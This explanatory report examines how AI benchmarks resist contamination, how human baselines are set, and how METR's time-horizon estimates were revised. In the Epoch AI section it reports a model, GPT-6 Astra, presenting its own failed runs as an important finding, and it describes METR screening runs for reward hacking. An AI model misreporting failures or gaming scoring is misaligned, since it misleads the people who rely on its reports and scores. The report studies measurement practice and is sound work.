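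1. They downloaded open-access case reports published in the first half of 2025 and selected 2,150, spread across 72 groups of diseases.
2. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into an opening scenario and three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow the patient from the first examination to long-term care, and many include scans or laboratory results.
3. A second copy of o3 criticised the questions, and the first one revised them until they were accurate and most of them were difficult. The team discarded any set that still failed after ten rounds, which left 2,092.
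4. A third copy rejected sets with apparent flaws, leaving 1,869. Then 239 doctors checked the rest against the original reports and approved 1,822, from which the team drew the final 1,407.

In a comparison on 200 reports, questions written by doctors cost $4,534 per 100 reports, while the full AI process cost $244. The doctors' questions were also easier. Three older or smaller models all answered 38.5% of them correctly, compared with 5.5% of the AI-written ones. The team still expects each update to take about 11 days and cost $53,500, including $45,000 for quality control, mostly by doctors.

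A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question about it correctly. Of the 26 models, o3 scored highest at 35.7% of cases, followed by GPT-5 at 35.5%, and the lowest score was 7.5%. This rule produces lower scores than an ordinary exam would. Cases average 4.7 questions, so a model that answered 80% of questions correctly would complete only about 35% of cases if its errors were independent. Because o3 also wrote and screened the questions, its narrow lead over GPT-5 is little evidence that it is the better model.

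To measure how a case's date affects scores, the team ran a pilot study with 200 cases from each half-year between early 2023 and early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly ten points lower on later ones. Other models showed the same pattern. The questions were new, so any contamination must have come from the case reports.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated medical knowledge. The pilot can't separate these causes, and the later cases may simply have been harder. With 200 cases in each group, the margin of error for a ten-point difference is about ten points. Agreement between models adds less evidence than it seems to, because a harder set of cases would lower all their scores. The team also skipped the doctors' checks in the pilot to save money, so some questions may have been faulty.

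The six-month cycle depends on the delay between collecting a model's training data and releasing the model, which Wang and colleagues assume is about six to eight months. A model released in December would then have a cutoff between April and June, so its training data couldn't include questions published in July. The data could still include many of the January to June case reports on which those questions are based. If developers shorten the delay, the questions themselves may also enter new models' training data before the next update.

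The team therefore keeps a smaller private test, which it renews every month, to catch developers who tune their models to the public one. In the first two months, the scores of the nine models listed stayed within 1.4 points of their public results. But each private set had only 140 items, so a score of 35% has a standard error of about four points, and the test could miss a substantial leak. The differences are also strangely uniform. All nine models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points above their public results in July and 1.2 to 1.4 points below them in August, whereas chance would normally move them by different amounts.

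### Text without questions, and questions without answers

Uncheatable Eval doesn't need questions at all. It measures how well a model predicts newly published text, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. A good predictor can compress text into fewer bits, because a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, while a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. The score is

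compression rate = 100 × (bits the model needs) / (8 × bytes in the original text)

A lower score is better. A text of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that encodes it in 480 bits scores 6%. Gemma-4-31B, the best of 80 models, averaged 6% on 7,000 texts collected for July 2026.

A new edition costs much less than one of LiveClin's because no one has to write questions or check answers. But the method needs the probability of every token in the text, which most commercial providers don't supply. It also applies only to base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so it can't assess the products that people use. Tan and colleagues found that models that compressed technical text better also scored higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.884. However, MMLU is an old public test, so contamination may have affected some of those scores.

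Uncheatable Eval becomes vulnerable to contamination once its texts are old enough for developers to train on them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this risk grows as each set of texts ages.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) instead keeps the same test items and keeps them private. It tests 53 models in 30 languages. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in the other it translates an English sentence into another language and back. The results, method and prompts are public, as are some examples that aren't in the test.

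The items still go to the companies whose models M-GATE tests. Burkert and colleagues ask for terms that rule out training or storage, but some providers don't offer them. Because the team doesn't replace the items, exposure grows with every new model. The team limits the damage by never sending the answers. A company that kept the grammar sentences would know that half of them contain errors, but it would need an expert to find out which half.

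### Separating leakage from difficulty

If a model does worse on fresh items than on old ones, the old items may have leaked or the fresh ones may be harder. A reference model that is too old to have seen either set can help to separate these explanations. In this invented example, the reference model's training cutoff is earlier than both sets:

| | Older items | Fresh items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
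| New model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Reference model | 65% | 58% | 7 points |

The reference model can't have memorised either set, so its 7-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the fresh items are. The new model's score drops by 20 points, so leakage inflated its score on the older items by an estimated 20 − 7 = 13 points. Without leakage, it would have scored about 67% on those items.

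The estimate depends on several assumptions. The new model must not have seen the fresh items, or its drop and the estimate will both be too small. The reference model must not have seen either set, and neither model may look up answers during the test. The extra difficulty must also affect both models equally. Percentage points are a crude scale for this, but log-odds, which are used to link two versions of a test, give almost the same answer here.

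Legitimate learning is harder to rule out. The older items appeared before the new model's cutoff but after the reference model's, so the new model may know more about that period without having seen any test item. For example, it might have read a new medical treatment guideline. The calculation counts any gain from this knowledge as leakage. It also does not detect training aimed at the test's format, because that training raises the new model's scores on both sets and the effect cancels out.

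The estimate is also uncertain because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 500 items in each set and independent errors, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 21 points. With 100 items in each set, it runs from about −5 to 31 points, so the result would be compatible with no leakage. If the two models tend to fail on the same items, the true intervals are somewhat narrower.

Testing a reference model from before 2023 could have shown whether LiveClin's later cases were harder. But such a model would probably score too low for the comparison to be useful, and many models from that period could not read the scans. A good reference model has to be too old to have trained on the test cases, strong enough to score well above zero, and still available to run. Openly available models are the safest choice because anyone can keep a copy.

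Fresh items can also become easier. Zhu and colleagues found that scientific papers became much more predictable to language models around March 2024. They think this is because people had begun to write more like ChatGPT. A model could therefore do better on recent text even if nothing had leaked and the model had not improved.

### Should a test be secret?

Keeping a benchmark private protects it from leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting it. Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner alone controls the questions, the scoring and who may take the test. Outsiders can't tell whether a gain in scores reflects better models or a favourable choice of questions.

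The choice of questions can strongly bias comparisons between models. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage and makes any new model look better by comparison. M-GATE has a similar problem, because its linguists selected sentences that had fooled a panel of models. Two of those models are among the lowest scorers on grammar. Readers know about this selection method only because Burkert and colleagues disclosed it.

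Ganhotra argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail listing the flaws reviewers found, any unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. OpenAI's two audits didn't meet this standard because, according to Ganhotra, the company never published its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to fully private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them.

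Burkert and colleagues accept that nobody else can reproduce an M-GATE score. They argue that another team could follow the published method to build a similar test and see whether it gives similar results. This would check the general findings, but it wouldn't find errors in M-GATE's own answer key. Such errors are a risk, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed.

Replacing test items regularly makes the dispute easier to resolve, because a tester can publish old items after they are retired. Outsiders can then check the test, though late, while new models are tested on items that are still secret. M-GATE lacks this advantage because it keeps the same items indefinitely.

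### Testing models like exam candidates

Wohnig and colleagues propose a supervised exam, modelled on university entrance tests, in which questions are kept secret, then replaced and later published. Ideally, independent examiners would write the questions before a model's release and keep them secret. All models would then take the exam at the same time under identical, monitored conditions, and nobody would use those questions for scoring again.

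Their prototype, PeerBench, works differently in some respects. Contributors write tests and register a digital fingerprint of each one, so that they can't alter it later without detection. The system runs each test on all registered models, and at least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2. A test's weight in the final score is

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

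where reputation is the contributor's record on earlier tests. If a contributor with a reputation of 50 submits one test rated 1.5 and another rated 0.5, their weights are 1.2 and 0.5. As new tests arrive, the system retires those with zero weight first and then the oldest, and publishes them with the models' answers. Participants would also put down a deposit, which they could lose for misconduct.

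Wohnig and colleagues discuss four objections. One is that public benchmarks help researchers find and fix errors quickly, so Wohnig and colleagues would release retired questions for practice. Another is hidden bias, which they would address with a board drawn from several institutions, published summaries of the topics covered, and the later release of every question. That release may come too late for some users, because a company could learn that a test was unfair only after it had bought the model and the developer had replaced it.

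The third objection is cost. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing body such as NIST could run the exams, funded by entry fees and public money. LiveClin's budget is $53,500 per update for a single subject, so an exam in many subjects would cost far more. The fourth objection is that researchers would get slower feedback. Wohnig and colleagues concede this but consider more reliable results worth the delay.

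Timing is the harder problem, because developers release models every few weeks and want scores immediately, while a fair exam requires them to wait for the next sitting. PeerBench's prototype prioritizes immediate scores, so a new model takes tests that its developer may already have seen when an earlier model from the same company answered them. Wohnig and colleagues expect the score to become fair once all the tests from before the model's arrival have been retired. The first score is therefore the least reliable, but it is also the one that buyers and journalists are most likely to use.

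Supervision is also incomplete in the PeerBench prototype, which sends questions to models on their developers' own servers and so has the same exposure problem as M-GATE. Reviewers gain standing by agreeing with the consensus, so a reviewer who correctly spots a flaw that the others missed would lose standing.

Fixed exam dates would solve the fairness problem within each group of models, but they would make it harder to compare groups because each exam has different questions. Examiners could run one old model snapshot on every exam as a common reference. The snapshot couldn't have learned questions written after its training, but if its provider withdrew it, examiners could no longer use it to compare new exams with earlier ones.

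## What makes a human baseline usable across model generations?

Human performance seems to be a more stable reference than an old model snapshot, which its provider can withdraw. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls human performance "a more static comparison point" than the latest models' scores. But a human baseline comes from particular people taking one test under particular conditions.

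### Which people, and under what conditions?

Suppose ten bookkeepers attempt the 500 tasks on which Model A scored 62%. They complete 40%, 45%, 50%, 52%, 55%, 58%, 60%, 66%, 70% and 84% of them. Their average is 58%, so Model A is better than the average bookkeeper and seven of the ten individually, but far behind the best one. It might be even further behind the ten working as a team, since they could give each task to whoever was best at it.

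The comparison with the average is also uncertain. When ten people's scores vary this much, the 95% interval for the average of similar bookkeepers runs from about 49% to 67%, which includes Model A's score. Narrowing the interval to three points either side of the average would take about 70 people. The best score is even harder to use as a reference because it tends to rise as more people take the test.

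Testing conditions can affect a human baseline as much as the choice of participants. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) gave people 960 two-choice questions about images from ten benchmarks. Online participants answered 66.9% correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

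The answer format also had a large effect. When the team restored all the original answer options (up to five) for 192 of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Part of that drop came from fewer lucky guesses.

The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that tests small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% under their most favourable conditions. They used only a sample of the questions and a fixed image size, so some details may have been too small to see, and their result isn't directly comparable with one from people who could zoom in. A model that scores 80% on V\* is above one human baseline and well below the other.

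Most benchmark papers don't give enough information to judge whether a human baseline is usable across model generations. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

The answer key can also put people at a disadvantage. Ying, Collins and colleagues paid 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations (*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, 2025). On average, they agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance. A model that scored 90% on that test would be better than people at predicting the benchmark's labels, but it might be worse at judging how a remark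 comes across to most people.

Ying and colleagues separate "human-level" performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also means making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. They would compare a model with the whole spread of human answers on a subjective question, but they accept that copying human mistakes in a mathematical proof would be pointless.

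### What should a report disclose?

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has three items for reports that include a human baseline and two for reports that don't.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
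| Human results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the models' test |
| Testing conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |
| No baseline: reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No baseline: alternative | Another way to interpret the score | Why the alternative is valid, and its main uncertainties |

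Much of the reasoning behind these items comes from a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, which McCaslin and colleagues cite throughout. Wei and colleagues criticize model reports for describing scores as above the human average without defining how expert those humans were. They also say that samples are often too small, and recommend calculating the required number of participants in advance. They warn that testers sometimes give people a shortened test to save money, which makes the human score harder to compare with the model's.

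STREAM illustrates full disclosure with an invented study. Fifteen experts with doctorates in biology have eight hours and may use the internet but not AI. They earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Their average score is 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Basic pay alone would come to $24,000, yet the result wouldn't clearly separate these experts from a model that scored 70%.

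Bonuses matter because unmotivated people produce a low baseline. This would overstate the model's danger in a safety report and make the product look better in an advertisement.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that testing people is sometimes illegal, too expensive or uninformative. Developers can then ask a panel of experts which scores would be worrying, or compare the model with a stronger one. They warn that comparing models only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, because a dangerous level of skill may look normal once several models have reached it.

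STREAM requires a model report to include all the details of a human baseline, even if somebody else collected the data. This is useful when developers reuse old baselines. However, none of the three items requires the date people took the test, so a report could earn full credit without disclosing that its baseline was four years old.

### Four people per question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how reliably models solve problems that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions. None of them had written or reviewed the question, and they worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were not allowed to use calculators, web searches or AI.

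The human solvers answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, with a median time of 1.5 minutes. The team kept a question only if at least three of its four solvers had answered it correctly, then removed many more in an audit for ambiguity and other faults. On the 136 remaining questions, the same solvers had answered 90.8% correctly.

The filter makes the second figure overestimate how well new people would do. Suppose every question were equally hard and each person had an 80% chance of getting it right. Keeping only the questions that at least three of four people solved would still raise the recorded accuracy to 87.5%, because it would discard the questions that more people happened to miss. A fair baseline for the final test would need four new people per question.

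The test has 136 original questions and three variants of each, for a total of 544. Although the questions are supposed to be easy for people, 12 of the 18 models beat the human baseline of 90.8% in a single attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 97.8%. The models were also at a disadvantage, because the test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

The benchmark's main measure is stricter. A model must get all four questions in a family right on each of four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra does this for 92.4% of families, and the weakest model for 18.6%. Nobody gave people the same test. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who has solved a puzzle once can usually solve it again. The test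 shows that models are still unreliable on simple tasks, but not that they are less reliable than people.

The hardest questions for people also differed from the hardest for models. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on visual ones (84%), while models scored 98% and 83% on these categories. These percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The choice of categories can therefore decide whether people or models score higher. For example, adding more logic puzzles would favour the models.

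### A sample of adults, or the standard for a job

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a much broader baseline. They would test systems on ten cognitive abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and give the same tests to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Each system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

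The percentage of adults a system outperforms could be a useful measure across model generations because it doesn't depend on how hard a test is. If a system outperforms 70% of adults on one memory test and its successor outperforms 90% on a newer one, the two results are roughly comparable, as long as both samples represent the same population and both tests measure memory. Raw scores of 70% and 90% would be much harder to compare because one test could be easier than the other.

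Estimating very high percentiles requires many participants. Only about one person in a sample of 100 would be above the 99th percentile, so a sample of that size couldn't locate that percentile precisely. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring systems to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. Their proposal contains only hypothetical profiles so far.

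A sample of ordinary adults is also the wrong reference for specialist work. Most adults would do badly on graduate-level chemistry, so a model that is mediocre at chemistry could reach the 99th percentile. A company that wants to replace a chemist needs to compare the model with chemists.

Epoch AI has tried something closer to that by grading models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

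The models may have met the easier criteria, so they aren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

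*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch AI on 17 November, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead all the others and still fall short of that standard.

The employee standard isn't strictly a human baseline, because it describes acceptable work rather than a group's measured performance. A good employee's first draft might also fall short of 100%. The standard is useful because it directly tests whether an employer would accept the work, and it doesn't depend on who took part in a study. But it reflects one small organisation's judgment, and another employer might accept work that Epoch AI would send back.

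The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that every model fails all the remaining ones, so a measure of progress towards automation should also count the removed task.

### How a baseline ages

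Human scores often go out of date because the questions change. In Humanity's First Exam, people tried only the original question in each family, so the 408 variants among its 544 questions have no human result. The variants were about as hard for models as the originals, but this is weak evidence about people, who find different things difficult. Running an anchor model on both versions of a test can show how much harder the new one is for models, but it can't replace human participants, because people might find the new version easier.

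Benchmarks that regularly replace their questions can't directly reuse an old human baseline for each new edition. LiveClin would need doctors to sit a new exam every six months. ForecastBench, in which people and models forecast future events, needs either new human forecasts for the new questions or a statistical way to link those questions to old ones.

The people a baseline measures may change even if the questions stay the same. For example, once accountants use AI every day, their accuracy may rise, and their skill without AI may rise or fall. New tools also change how long people take to complete tasks, which affects measures based on human working time, such as METR's time horizons.

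It is also becoming harder to ensure that participants don't use AI. A hypothetical study in STREAM allows the internet but forbids AI assistance, a rule that is difficult to follow when search engines show AI-written answers above their results. Paid participants working from home also have a reason to cheat if their bonus depends on their score. If participants use AI, comparing a model with the human baseline partly means comparing it with another model.

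Kang and colleagues used attention checks to exclude careless participants, but these checks don't reliably catch someone who carefully copies questions into a chatbot. Testing in person is safer. The pattern of errors can also help show whether participants used AI. In Humanity's First Exam, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, so probably not many of them secretly used AI, though a few may have.

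Finally, stronger models need harder tests, which fewer people are qualified to take, and the best-qualified people may have written the questions. Expert participants also cost more. Ying and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour to judge everyday situations, whereas the biologists in STREAM's example earn $200. STREAM lets developers leave out a human baseline if weaker models have already scored well above human experts. This saves money, but the claim that the new model is better than experts then depends entirely on the older comparison.

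### When must people take the test again?

Testers can compare a new model with an old human baseline without testing people again, as long as the questions, scoring rules and conditions are unchanged and they describe the result accurately. Years later, they can still say that a model "scored higher than 15 biologists who worked without AI in 2025", but they would need evidence about biologists today to say that it is "better than biologists".

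If a benchmark's owner corrects the answer key or removes faulty questions, testers can rescore people's original answers without testing anyone again, as long as they kept those answers. Kang and colleagues plan to release every response from their study for this kind of reuse. If testers keep only the average score, the baseline can't be corrected, and after a revision as large as FrontierMath's it couldn't usefully be compared with new scores.

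Testers need to collect new human answers when they add questions. They also need to do so when they change the format or viewing conditions, given how much these affected people's scores in HumanVQA. If testers give the model a tool that the people didn't have, they should either test people with that tool or state that they are comparing people without it to a model with it. That comparison can be reasonable, for instance when a company is deciding whether to replace its existing way of working.

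It is harder to know when people's skills have changed enough to matter. Testers could give a sample of the old questions to a small new group, recruited in the same way and working under the same conditions. If the new group does about as well as the old one, the rest of the baseline is probably still usable. But with only ten people whose scores varied as much as the bookkeepers', testers couldn't tell a five-point change from random variation. Retesting is most useful when the model and the human baseline have similar scores, because a five-point change doesn't matter if the model leads by 30.

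### Should the test be people against AI at all?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to treating a problem as solved once an AI working alone beats people. They argue that benchmarks steer research, so this practice encourages developers to build replacements for workers. It also neglects skills that matter in a colleague, such as asking questions or admitting uncertainty. They propose measuring how much better people perform with AI.

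Research by Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team less useful, because people can't predict when a more complex system will be wrong. Similarly, people with a chatbot did worse than people without one in the Oxford medical study. A test of the chatbots alone would not have shown this.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI on its own. They say such tests answer a different question, and they accept that a self-driving car needs them. Under their three-level plan, developers would screen every model with ordinary benchmarks, use simulated people to improve designs quickly, and save tests with real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show too little of the bias, fatigue and variety of real users.

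Cost is the main practical objection, since researchers have to obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. Kulveit and colleagues reply that shared platforms would lower the cost, and they point to the well-developed market for recruiting people to clinical trials. But clinical trials are slow, and a new model may replace the tested one before a study ends.

To measure how much AI helps people, researchers still need a human baseline from a group that works without it, ideally recruited at the same time and given the same tasks. The result depends on both the model and the users' experience with it. A team that does badly in its first week with a new model may do much better after a month, even if the model hasn't changed.

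## What happened when one comparison with human experts was kept up to date?

METR, a non-profit research group, has kept one comparison with human experts up to date through many generations of models. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds about half the time. METR has since changed the tasks, the software and the statistics, and it has published the results of individual runs, so outsiders can check how much each change mattered.

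Many people rely on the resulting chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. They range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours.
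2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. Each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every run counts as a pass or a fail.
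4. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. To estimate the margin of error, it resamples the families, tasks and runs at random many times and refits the curve each time.

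Suppose h is 120 minutes and β is 1. For a 30-minute task, log h − log t is log 4, so the exponential term is 1/4 and the predicted success rate is 1/1.25, or 80%. This model's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. The predicted success rate is 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to 7.5 minutes.

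A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across 26 models, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. So running a model again after a failure helps less often than a 50% success rate suggests.

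The contractors in METR's human comparison start each task without knowing the project, and METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon also isn't the length of time a model can work alone.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* was the first large revision. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time of 53 others, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks with human times of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

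METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Change | Old estimate | New estimate |
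|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour, although the model was the same. In the old results, GPT-4 also seemed to have improved considerably between its 0314 and 1106 versions, but in the new results the two are almost level. The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

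The trend became steeper because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models from before 2023.

Even the organization that revises a figure may keep publishing the old one. In January, METR revised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to over three and a half hours. Months later, its own page explaining the method still gave the old figure of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

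### New tasks, new software or chance?

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two effects, it ran some models on the same tasks in both programs. Three models have results for all four combinations, again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
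|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software made little difference to any of these models' results on the new tasks. This supports METR's view that the estimates changed mostly because of new tasks and chance. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them.

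However, the effects of tasks and software don't simply add up. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria but by 53% in Inspect. For GPT-4o, changing either the tasks or the software cut the estimate from about nine minutes to six, and changing both cut it only to five. With intervals this wide, chance could explain much of the difference, so nobody can say exactly how much of a revision came from each cause.

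METR points out that the new estimates mostly fall within the old intervals. This is a weak check, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so their estimates should agree more closely than the intervals require. The new estimate for GPT-4 1106 is just outside its old interval.

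METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It accepted a small change in what the time horizon measures to get a better set of tasks.

### Why few long tasks have measured human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take at least eight hours. Researchers estimated the times for the other 26. Before the revision, six of the 14 long tasks had measured times, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times.

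METR's announcement doesn't explain why the number is so low, but its researchers have described the general reasons elsewhere. In a March 2026 METR note, Alexander Barry writes that a task has no measured time if METR didn't ask anyone to try it, nobody chose to, or nobody succeeded. Cost is another reason. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, writes in a separate METR note that creating tasks and timing people on them were both "super expensive". Having four people attempt each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 832 hours of skilled work (26 tasks × 4 people × 8 hours), and some attempts would fail.

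Researchers' estimates of how long a task takes are a poor substitute for timing people as they do it. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, while 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging helps only with measured times, and with four successful attempts it would reduce the factor of three to about 1.6.

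Random errors also probably make the longest tasks seem longer than they are, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its recorded time is too high. This would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. Barry's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

### The models outgrow the tasks

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves, known as regularization, had made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. The penalty had tended to raise estimates for strong models and lower them for weak ones, which also made progress look slightly faster than it was.

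In his note, which appeared later that month, Barry found that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approached the limit of the suite. His example was Claude Opus 4.6, which had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours. The better results lowered the horizon because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later.

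The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination could have caused this, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the tasks. Barry suspects instead that the model is very good at a few of them, which involve optimising code. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

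All these figures are within the official uncertainty range for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says the range is so wide because the test is nearly saturated. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A few unsolved tasks aren't enough to show the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half.

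On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe the May addition as the chart's last update.

The chart fell behind because of slow evaluations as well as saturation. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take about a day. Its staff first get the model working, choose a scaffold and test it on a small separate set of tasks. Afterwards, they repeat runs that failed for technical reasons and look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task properly. Software flags some of the suspicious runs, but several people review them before METR publishes a result.

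METR also doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without estimates. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, so readers can't judge a model's capability from its absence.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on skills that could help speed up AI research. The update includes tasks that would take people much longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

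*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing *The Information*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It adds that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

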